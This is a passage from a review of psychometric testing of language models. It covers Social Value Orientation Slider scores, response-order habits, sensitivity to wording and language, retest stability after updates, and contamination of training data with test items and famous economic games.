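| Habit | Mean for self | Mean for other | Angle | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 78.3 | 66.7 | 30.5° | Prosocial |
| Always the middle option | 80.3 | 62.8 | 22.9° | Prosocial, barely |
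| Always the last option | 81.7 | 58.3 | 14.7° | Individualist |
| Random choice, long-run average | 80.1 | 62.6 | 22.7° | Prosocial, barely |

A model that always answers "1" gets the score of a considerate person, and one that always answers "9" gets the score of a self-interested person. The score from six random answers varies around the average with a standard deviation of roughly 13 degrees, so a model answering at random is about equally likely to be classified as prosocial or individualist.

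A respondent who ignores the content of a balanced personality questionnaire scores at the midpoint, but the Slider has no such neutral point. Its items cover only part of the possible payoffs, and most of them give both people more than 50. A respondent who ignores the content therefore scores almost exactly on the line between "prosocial" and "individualistic", two categories that sound like opposites.

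The simplest way to expose these habits is to shuffle the nine options and ask again. If a model always takes the first option, reversing the order drops its score from 30.5 to 14.7 degrees, although the choices are the same. Shuffling the six items, as the online version for people does, would not help, because the first option within each item stays first. Averaging over both option orders cancels the bias but gives 22.6 degrees for such a model, so even a corrected score near 23 may contain no information about preferences.

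The secondary items provide another check, because item 13 is item 5 with the order reversed. A model that always takes the first option keeps 100 and gives 50 in item 5, then keeps 50 and gives 100 in item 13. The two items work like forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements.

Researchers can also check whether the choices form a consistent ranking. The six primary items compare four outcomes in pairs. Always taking the first option means preferring 100/50 to 50/100, 50/100 to 85/85, 85/85 to 85/15, and 85/15 to 100/50, which is circular. Always taking the last option produces the same circle in reverse. Murphy and colleagues found consistent rankings in 98% of people.

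However, passing the ranking check once isn't strong evidence. A respondent who picked one end of each item at random would still produce a consistent ranking 37.5% of the time (24 of the 64 possible patterns). A model that always picks the middle option would also pass, since its choices never favour one outcome over another. It would choose 75/75 in both item 5 and item 13. Shuffling the options at random would reveal this, because the middle position would then hold a different pair each time.

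### Do default models have an orientation?

There are three separate questions about SVO in models: whether a model has an SVO, whether it can act out one that somebody assigns, and whether the assigned SVO makes it a better simulation of people. Most research addresses the second, and there is little evidence that models have an SVO of their own. Ye and colleagues report in their review that SVO tests mostly find prosocial tendencies in models, but they cite only one study for this.

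*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports Slider scores for eight models without an assigned orientation: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5. All ran with reasoning switched off. The researchers asked each item separately and read the model's probabilities for the numbers 1 to 9. They used only the five most likely tokens, so at least four of the nine options always counted as having zero probability.

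They varied two things that shouldn't affect a stable preference. First, they told the model either that it was a participant and should choose what it preferred, or that it was an expert predicting what a participant would choose. Scores tended to be higher when the model was predicting. Most models changed little, but GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the options were in their standard order. The higher score is a reasonable prediction, since most people are prosocial, but it reflects what the model has learned about people, not what it would choose itself.

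Second, the researchers reversed the order of the options. The average score fell, as did the scores of Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano, as would happen if the models favoured the first options. GPT-5.4's score rose, as would happen if it favoured the last ones. Saponara and colleagues conclude that the scores are closer to profiles created by the task than to stable social preferences.

The models' average scores all fell between 8 and 37 degrees, and both of those values are among the most common human scores. Every habit in the table above also gives a score in that range, so the averages are weak evidence that the models have human-like preferences.

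The default scores also had no detectable relationship with how the same models played a game about sharing a growing pot. This is weak evidence either way. With only eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and in humans, social value orientation correlates with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at only 0.24.

A second study from the same month supports the view that a default score may not carry over to other tasks. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen kinds of choice task, including allocations like those in the Slider. Without a persona prompt, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and the other player's payoff, but in three strategic games they gave the other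 player's payoff almost no weight.

Other researchers infer SVO from what a model writes. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) labels the reasoning of agents that share a limited resource, some as subordinates and some as a boss or king. For subordinates, it labelled up to 94% of GPT-4o-mini's reasoning and up to 83% of o4-mini's as individualistic. But the agents were playing roles in a setting where, according to the paper, they optimise their own payoff directly, so the label may describe the task more than the model. The paper also leaves out the competitive category, so its percentages aren't comparable with Slider results.

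### Acting out an assigned orientation

The first study to give models the Slider appears to be Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude and Vicuna-13B. The researchers asked each model to describe a person with altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive values, then to answer the six items while pretending to be that person. The study had no default condition in which models answered without a persona.

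GPT-4 came closest to the assigned values. Nearly all the models did well when told to be prosocial and worse when told to be competitive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that balanced choices need less reasoning and that safety training may discourage competitive answers. The scoring could also explain part of the gap. Random answers average 22.7 degrees, which is about 14 degrees from the nearest ideal prosocial score but 39 degrees from the ideal competitive score of −16.26. A model that often answered at random instead of following its assigned values would therefore still score fairly well when told to be prosocial.

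At least one model seems to have lost track of which payoff was its own. In a sample conversation printed in the paper, a model playing an altruist chose the middle option in item 1, which gave it 85 and the other person 50, though it could have given the other person 85 without reducing its own payoff. It explained that it was giving the other person 85 and keeping only 50. Its stated motive fitted the role, but it had swapped the two payoffs.

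Newer models follow such instructions much better. Abels and colleagues estimated what share of the weight a model put on money went to the other player's payoff, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In the choice tasks, the average was 0.009 when models were told to care only about their own payoff and 0.958 when they were told to care only about the other player's. In the strategic games, the averages were 0.052 and 0.929. So the three models that were inconsistent by default were quite consistent when told what to value, at least at the extremes.

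Assigned orientations also change behaviour in longer simulations. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025), agents told to be "proself" delivered less than they had promised in trades more often than prosocial agents did, and ended with resources worth 300 on average, compared with 343. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash played settlers on Mars who must maintain shared infrastructure while competing for points. Players described as selfish put 8.3 blocks of time into the infrastructure, compared with 40.8 for those described as cooperative. Players with an assigned SVO angle also behaved in line with it.

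An assigned angle isn't always comparable with a Slider score. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave simulated leaders angles from −45 to 90 degrees and used the Slider's cutoffs to divide them into categories. But the Slider can only produce scores from −16.26 to 61.39, so a leader assigned 80 degrees couldn't score 80 even if it followed the assignment perfectly.

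### Does an assigned orientation make simulations more human?

A model told to be selfish may not behave the way selfish people do. To find out whether it does, researchers need to compare it with people whose social value orientation (SVO) they have measured. Slumbers and colleagues had human data only for four cultural groups, such as "egalitarian communitarian", not for SVO. The groups ranked in the same order in the model as in people for how often they took points at the expense of the infrastructure, but the model's rates varied more, from 4 to 15% compared with 8 to 14% in people.

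Saponara and colleagues made the comparison with SVO itself, using the Centipede Game. Two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to take 75% of a pot, which ends the game and leaves the other player with 25%. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. If nobody has taken it after six turns, each player gets nothing in the "zero-end" version and 140 points in the "fair-end" version.

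Passing can make both players richer, but a player who passes risks letting the other take the larger share. Two purely selfish players would stop on the first turn. In the fair-end version, the last player would take 180 rather than accept 140, so the player before would take 150 rather than be left with 60, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier turn.

Without an assigned social value orientation (SVO), most models played far more rigidly than people. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, while GPT-5.4 always took from the third turn on. The researchers then used 56 patterns from people's Slider answers in the human experiment. For each pattern, they showed the model the six choices, the resulting angle and its label, such as "prosocial", and told it to act accordingly. They weighted the results by how common each pattern was among the people.

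Higher angles made the models more willing to pass. The researchers fitted a single curve to all eight models for the third turn of the fair-end game. On that curve, the chance of taking falls from about 70% at 8 degrees to 35% at 37 degrees. In the zero-end game, it falls from 74% to 50% over the same range.

Assigning orientations shrank the average gap between the models' and people's probabilities of taking from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game. For the best combinations of model and prompt, the gap fell to about 0.1. The simulations became more human, but often not enough to be useful. In the zero-end game, only Qwen 3.5 27B and GPT-5.4 Mini matched people better than a player who flipped a coin at every turn would have. In the fair-end game, five of the eight models did.

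The coin is an important comparison because much of the original error came from models repeating the same choice. If half of people take at some turn, a model that always takes is off by 0.5, and almost any added variety in its choices will reduce that error. A lower error than the coin's therefore requires more than variety, but it doesn't show that a model reasons about the game as people do. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the best match in the fair-end game, yet it had less than a 23% chance of passing a six-question comprehension test on the payoffs.

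The study also compares whole populations rather than individuals, so it doesn't show that a model given one person's Slider answers can predict how that person played. A direct test would give the model each person's own answers, then somebody else's, and check whether their own answers predicted their moves better.

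## Changes of wording and repeated testing

If a score describes a lasting property of a model, it should stay about the same when the model is tested again. A language model can be retested in four different ways, and it can pass one of these tests easily but fail another.

### Four ways to repeat a test

The simplest test is to send the same prompt twice. The model hasn't changed, so any difference in its answers comes from random sampling or tiny numerical differences in the calculation. The questionnaires that Plisiecki and colleagues gave to 50 default models happened to include three items twice, with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly only 70.5% of the time. The models' average answers were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.915 for 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires with the same scale.

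The tester can also reword the items, shuffle them or relabel the answers while keeping the meaning the same. Psychologists call such versions parallel forms. The tester can also keep the questions but change the context, by asking in another language or while the model is writing a news article. Finally, the tester can repeat the test on the same product after its developer has updated it, which means comparing two models that share a name. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that this has no parallel in classical psychometrics.

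Sending a model the same prompt twice is a much easier test than a human retest, though the workflow paper treats the two as directly equivalent. A person who retakes a questionnaire after eight weeks comes back in a different mood, with other things on their mind. A model that gets the same prompt again is more like a person who answers a question, forgets doing so and answers it again a second later. A human retest is informative because the person is the same but the circumstances have changed, so its closest counterpart is the same model answering the same test under different circumstances.

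Sending the same prompt many times can't make up for using only one wording. Suppose a researcher uses n wordings and repeats each one r times. If σ_w² is the variance that comes from the wording and σ_e² is the variance from random sampling, the error in the average score has a variance of

σ_w²/n + σ_e²/(nr)

Repeating one wording a thousand times almost eliminates the variance in the average score that comes from random differences between repeats, but it doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of wording. Using ten wordings with ten repeats each takes a tenth as many answers and cuts the variance from wording by 90%.

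### The dictator game in ten wordings

In *Benevolent Dictators?* (November 2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues used this design for the dictator game. They reported results for eight models without persona prompts: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each one ten times at a temperature of 1, for up to 100 answers per condition.

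In the basic version, the model had 10 dollars to divide and a system prompt that described it only as a helpful assistant. The researchers changed one thing at a time. They tried eight system prompts, including an empty one and the long ones from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products. They also tried eight amounts, some with 10 or 20 decimal places, and eight units, including litres of water and kilograms of rice.

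Most models tended to split the money equally. When they didn't, they usually gave away more than half, except for Qwen, which more often kept the larger share. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split in every condition. Gemini, Grok and to some extent Mixtral were erratic. Gemini's split changed sharply with small changes in the instructions, and it became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people become less generous.

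Short system prompts mostly made little difference, but DeepSeek's and Grok's long system prompts each made several models clearly more generous. (The paper lists Llama both among the models that shifted and among those that didn't.) So a company that gives a model its own long system prompt can't assume that the model will behave as it did in a test with a one-line prompt.

The most telling result is that Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". BTC is just the abbreviation for Bitcoin, so no preference about money can explain the difference. A difference between litres of water and dollars is less telling, because dividing water and dividing money are different tasks, which a model might reasonably treat differently.

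Some of the erratic behaviour could come from the measurement. Each model first answered freely, then converted its own answer into the amounts kept and given. A model that sometimes swapped the two amounts would look extremely generous on some trials. The score would still be unreliable, but some of the instability would come from the conversion rather than the model's choices.

### Changing how the model answers

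Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, changed the answer format instead of the question. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on five decisions from four games, including the dictator game and both roles in the ultimatum game. The models first answered with any amount, then chose from 21 listed options. Changing the format significantly altered the answers in 55% of the 20 combinations of model and decision, while giving a model a persona, such as an age or an occupation, altered them in 35.7% of the combinations.

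These percentages count statistically significant changes of any size. When GPT-4o could name any amount, it said in all 100 runs that it would accept an ultimatum offer of 1 dollar. The list of options went up in steps of 5 and didn't include 1, so GPT-4o had to give a different answer. Because its 100 original answers were identical, even a move to 0 or 5 would count as significant.

In a more convincing experiment from the same paper, models made 25 decisions about dividing points between themselves and another person, with the exchange rate between their points and the other person's varying. The researchers scored how well each set of choices fitted any consistent preference, with 1 as a perfect fit. Llama scored 0.968, about as well as people do, when it made the decisions one after another, but 0.756 when it had to make all 25 in a single reply. GPT-4o and DeepSeek stayed above 0.99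 either way. So whether a small model appears to have coherent preferences can depend on how the tester collects its answers.

### Two early studies with opposite verdicts

The first large studies of rewording in personality questionnaires disagreed completely. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 items from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, using three versions of the instructions, each from a different earlier research group. The table shows the openness scores, with each model's rank in brackets.

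| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.48 (1st) | 3.32 (1st) | 2.57 (4th) |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.11 (2nd) | 3.90 (2nd) |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.00 (3rd) | 2.11 (4th) | 4.43 (1st) |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.55 (4th) | 2.85 (3rd) | 3.07 (3rd) |

The models ran at a temperature of 0.01, so rerunning any one column should reproduce it almost exactly, with a correlation close to 1 between runs. But the correlation between wording 1 and wording 3 is −0.13. A researcher who used only the first wording would find that ChatGPT was the most open of the four models, while one who used only the third would find it the least open, and both results would be highly repeatable.

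Response bias may explain much of this. Wording 3 defined 1 as agree and 5 as disagree, and ChatGPT scored between 2.47 and 2.68 on all five traits. When the researchers swapped the meanings of 1 and 5, it scored between 3.22 and 3.60 on all five. A model would produce this pattern if it gave much the same numbers whichever way the scale ran. Reversing the scale for reverse-keyed items should have cancelled most of this bias, so the scoring may not have corrected for it.

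Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They gave a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. They tested each model in 2,500 settings, combining five versions of the instructions, five versions of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two answer orders. Across all the settings, GPT-3.5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for people's scores, so the researchers concluded that the model was consistent.

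The human figure describes how much people differ from each other, while the model's describes how much one respondent's scores vary, so a fairer comparison is with one person's variation between tests. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and a retest correlation of 0.8, the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √(1 − 0.8), or 0.31. GPT-3.5 still does well by this measure, since its scores changed about as much with different wording, languages and labels as a person's scores change over a few weeks.

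Gupta and colleagues found much larger shifts than Huang and colleagues, even though Huang's team included all three of Gupta's instruction templates. Gupta's team presented the items one at a time, while Huang's team presented 17 to 27 together, so the model could keep its answers consistent with each other. Averages over many settings can also hide combinations that change the results. In 77 of the 2,500 settings, GPT-3.5 gave a clearly different profile. Nearly all of these 77 had numeric labels, a descending scale and questions in Arabic or Chinese, though none of these features had an obvious effect overall.

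### Larger models and more wordings

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 25 open models of 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. It added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 for an experiment on reasoning. The models answered questionnaires on the Big Five and on dark traits, with the items in 250 orders and 100 paraphrases of each item, mostly at temperature zero.

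Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewriting the items to suit a language model ("is depressed, blue" became "focuses on negative aspects") didn't make answers more consistent. Letting models reason before answering made their answers vary more. Keeping earlier answers in one long conversation, rather than starting fresh ones, made large models more consistent and small models much less consistent.

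The figure of 0.3 is for answers to single questions. Trait scores may vary less, because each one on this questionnaire averages 8 to 10 answers. If the answers vary independently, the trait score has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. But if a new order shifts all the answers for a trait in the same direction, the trait score varies as much as the single answers do. The larger models also gave more extreme answers, and answers already close to 5 have little room to vary.

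The size of a wording effect is easier to judge when the same experiment also changes the trait. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, including two from the Gemma 4 family, answer as five different characters. Each character had 625 equivalent prompts, which combined five versions each of the character description, the instruction, the item and the answer labels. In most models, changing the instruction or the labels (A to E instead of 1 to 5, for instance) affected the answers more than paraphrasing the item did. For many items, differences between equivalent prompts explained more of the variation in answers than differences between characters. The descriptions may have said too little about the Big Five to make the characters distinct, and larger models might do better.

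*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the effect of question format on models' cultural values with real differences between countries. The study put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a change of format could make a model seem to match a different country.

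Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The model produced a ranking when it had to favour one country in each comparison, but when the researchers added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. This doesn't prove that the model treats lives equally in practice, since it may only have learned that neutrality is the proper answer.

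### Other languages and other tasks

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can be identified from its answers. In April 2026 they gave seven questionnaires on personality, morality and related topics to nine default models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. Each model answered all 157 items five times in English and five times in Chinese. The researchers then trained a program on some of the completed questionnaires and had it guess which model had produced each of the others.

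Within one language, the program was right 81 to 84% of the time, whether it used the answers alone or also the pattern of items the model failed to answer. Guessing would have been right 11% of the time. Accuracy fell across languages but stayed well above chance, with a best result of 78% when the program learned from English and was tested on Chinese, and 73% in the other direction.

This is good evidence that models differ in lasting ways, but it does little to show how they differ. A steady habit of choosing 4 would also identify a model. The items left unanswered after five attempts were enough to identify the right model 67 to 78% of the time. The share of these items ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and every model left more unanswered in English than in Chinese. The researchers didn't try a second set of instructions until June, so any change in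 the scores could come from the wording or from changes to the models in between.

The effect of changing the language can also depend on the wording. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), changing the language moved GPT-3.5's economic score on a political questionnaire by 2.1 points with the official items but by almost nothing with paraphrased ones. Within English, the paraphrases raised the economic scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points, yet answers to individual items were strongly correlated between the two versions. A correlation can stay high even when every answer shifts in the same direction, so researchers need to report changes in the average as well.

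The surrounding task may matter more than the wording. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between countries on questions such as which has "better vibes". The models answered either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Their choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two contexts, and these differences were far larger than those from paraphrasing or changing the temperature. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices changed the most, and those of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed the least. Some of this variation may be competent writing, since a good Reddit post should read differently from a school essay. But if a model's preference changes with the task, users can't rely on it to predict what the model will prefer in the next one.

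### After an update

Huang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 their questionnaire every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024. OpenAI replaced the model with a newer version during that time, but the scores didn't change significantly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which behaviour did change. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

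Even a model name tied to one fixed version doesn't guarantee the same behaviour over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that answers drifted under a fixed identifier for a Claude 4.6 model. One component of the model's yes-no bias halved while another stayed exactly the same. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in all runs in a later configuration. The software around a model can change even when the model doesn't. Such changes aren't evidence against a trait in the version tested, but they limit how long the published score remains useful.

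### How much change is too much?

People respond to framing too, so it would be unfair to demand that models never change their answers. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people favoured breaking a rule in about 57% of dilemmas, and adding a detail about personal relationships raised this by about 12 percentage points. Since a relationship can be a reason to act differently, this comparison helps defend a model that gives less when a dictator game becomes a negotiation over rent. It is a poor defence of a model that gives more when the currency is written as "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", because an abbreviation is no reason to act differently. Gupta and colleagues also cite two studies in which reversing the answer options left people's personality scores unchanged.

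For a single model, one reasonable limit is the change that would be surprising in a person. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts an index from psychology that divides the change in a score by the standard error of the difference,

s√(2(1 − r))

where s is the standard deviation between respondents and r is the retest correlation. With the human values of 0.7 and 0.8, this comes to 0.44 points. A change of more than about twice that, or 0.9 points on a five-point scale, would be unusual in a person whose trait hadn't changed. If two equivalent wordings regularly move a model's score by more than 0.9, the score shouldn't count as a trait. ChatGPT's openness fell by 1.9 points between wordings 1 and 3. GPT-3.5's typical variation in the study by Huang and colleagues was well inside the limit.

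Ranking models requires a stricter limit on variation from wording, because default models differ from each other much less than people do. For two wordings to agree about as well as a human test and retest, with a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation from wording can be at most half the standard deviation between models, not counting shifts that move every model equally. If the standard deviation from wording is 0.3, as it is for GPT-3.5, the models' true scores would need a standard deviation of at least 0.6, close to that of people. A score can therefore be steady enough to describe one model as fairly agreeable but not steady enough to show which of two models is more agreeable.

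## Test items and games in the training data

A model may also give steady answers because its training data included material about the test. Psychologists and economists have published the standard questionnaires and games for decades, along with scoring instructions, typical results and commentary. Contamination is the presence of such material in a model's training data.

In an exam, contamination raises the score because the leaked answer is the right one. Changing the question slightly can reveal the contamination, since the score may then drop sharply. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* describes a test of reasoning about false beliefs on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object in the story was placed on a box instead of in it.

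A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so contamination can move the score in any direction, depending on what the model has read. The items alone don't indicate how to answer them, and the scoring key shows which answers count as extraverted but not whether to be extraverted. Published results could pull answers towards the human average, and opinions about which traits are good could pull them towards the desirable end. The dictator game has at least three well-known answers: giving nothing, as simple game theory predicts; splitting the money equally; and giving 28%, the human average. A contaminated model could produce any of them, and no drop in accuracy would reveal the contamination.

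### Recalling an item and recognising its purpose

Recalling an item's wording, recognising which construct it measures and recognising that a test is under way are three different things. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, on four questionnaires about the Big Five, values, moral views and dark traits.

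The models' recall of test items was patchy. Given a questionnaire's name and an item's number, they wrote text whose similarity in meaning to the real item averaged 0.31 out of a maximum of 1. A short definition of the trait scored 0.32, so the average model did no better than someone who knew only the item's topic. Models filled in a missing key word, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", 39% of the time on average, though GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.

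The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at matching test items to traits, while guessing would give 0.2 on a Big Five questionnaire. GPT-5 also identified how many points each answer earns, with an average error of 0.01 points. When the researchers asked for answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, compared with about 1.7 for random answers on a five-point scale.

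Much of this requires no memory of the test, though Han and colleagues treat all of it as contamination. Anyone who knows the word "talkative" can tell that "I am talkative" is about extraversion. Newly written items would be a useful control. If a model matched those to traits equally well, it would be relying on the meaning of the words. A model can also hit a target score on request, as many job applicants could on a personality test, but that doesn't show that it aims for one when nobody asks.

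### Answers that change when a test becomes obvious

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire without a persona prompt. They varied the number of items per prompt and started a new conversation for each batch. When the number of items per prompt increased from one to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Both changes are larger than one human standard deviation.

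More items give the model more clues that it is taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from five randomly chosen items over 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. But a longer prompt could change the answers for other reasons, for instance if the model keeps its answers consistent. Salecha and colleagues therefore told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and asked it one question at a time. This had about the same effect as asking five questions at once, which is good evidence that recognition matters. The answers also shifted by a similar amount when the items were paraphrased, so the effect doesn't depend on recalling the exact wording.

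Recognition doesn't determine the size of the shift, though. Going from one item to ten moved Claude 3 Opus's scores by 0.41 points on average, barely more than GPT-3.5's 0.34, and Claude 3 Haiku's by only 0.22. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the experiment on newer ones. The result still matters for reading published scores, because whether items are asked separately or together could by itself make the same model look calm or fairly anxious.

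### Questionnaire profiles and replies to users

If recognisable wording helps produce a model's profile, less recognisable wording should change that profile. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this with eight open models, two each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. The main comparison used no persona prompts.

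The researchers first gave the models two Big Five questionnaires, with 44 and 10 items, and two questionnaires about ten human values such as benevolence and power, with 40 and 21 items. They then used 104 real requests for help or advice, taken from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column. Each request came with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely these replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a trait if people's ratings of it correlated at 0.30 or more with their questionnaire scores for that trait.

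Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to write the replies, instead of asking it to rate them. For each request, they averaged log P(reply | request) over the replies that expressed a given trait, then averaged the results over requests. A higher score means the model is more likely to write replies expressing that trait.

The table shows how closely the methods agreed on the order of a model's values or traits, as a rank correlation averaged over the eight models.

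| Comparison | Values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other far better than with the replies. Models varied widely. On the short Big Five questionnaire, the correlation with the replies was 0.90 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.80 for Gemma 3 27B, although a correlation based on five traits is very noisy. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods measure at least partly related things.

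Scoring replies by adding up their log-probabilities penalises long replies, whatever they express. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a 50-token reply scores about −35 and a 100-token reply about −69. After the researchers corrected for length, the questionnaires still agreed significantly better with each other than with the replies. But some requests also have more predictable replies than others, which could affect the order of the traits. The method also covers only prepared replies, not what the models would have written freely.

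On the questionnaires, models gave similar answers to items for the same trait. An item's trait explained 49% of the variation in answers on the long Big Five questionnaire, compared with 9% by chance. In the replies, it explained no more than chance. Differences in the replies' length and topic could hide a real tendency, so the result for the replies is weaker evidence than it looks.

The wording of the items may explain this. Models identified which construct a questionnaire item measured fairly well, scoring 0.69 to 0.83 out of 1 on average, but scored only 0.09 for the requests and replies. The researchers therefore rewrote 84 questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of somebody who keeps a conversation going after others run out of things to say. The share of variation explained by the trait then fell from 49% to 24% on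 the Big Five questionnaire and from 53% to 43% on the values questionnaire, though the second fall wasn't statistically significant. Agreement with the replies improved.

This is the best evidence so far that obvious wording makes models look more consistent than they are. It isn't conclusive, because the rewritten items are also more specific. Not everyone who claims to be talkative keeps talking after everyone else has stopped, so human answers to the rewritten items might be less consistent too.

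Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect, at least for values. In four pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the share of variation that the value explained from 42% to 61% with the original items, but left it at 45% with the rewritten ones. Tuning also raised scores for desirable traits in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires, but only 7 of 12 in the replies.

Song and colleagues then had seven of the models play demographic characters, such as a person over 80 or a left-wing person, and compared the changes in the models' values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), the match averaged 0.60 for the long values questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. When a model played someone aged 20 to 39, the match was 0.95 on that questionnaire but −0.26 in its replies. Researchers who check a simulated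 population only with questionnaires could therefore badly overestimate how closely the characters will behave like the people they represent.

### Games with famous results

The same problem affects games. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) criticised an experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery and two colleagues in which populations of models seemed to develop social conventions. In each round, two models each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. After many rounds with changing partners, every model used the same letter, although none could see the whole population.

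Barrie and Törnberg objected that the outcome would look the same whether the models had developed a convention themselves or reproduced what their training data contained about such games. They gave the rules to 14 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and identified the best move. They were less good at predicting the ending, though many did so correctly.

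Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model uses its knowledge of the game. Nothing in the literature determines which letter a population will settle on. The textbook advice is to keep an established convention, but a small committed group could overturn one in their experiment. When they asked the models, all of them assumed they had a single opponent, against whom it makes sense to keep repeating the first successful letter. If every pair in a population did so, the population would never agree.

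These are good replies for a game whose outcome the literature leaves open, but they don't help with the dictator and ultimatum games, whose typical results are well known. Flint Ashery and colleagues themselves say that contamination may rule out testing models with the ultimatum game. In informal tests they ran in early 2024, most models' answers attributed the choices to the existing literature.

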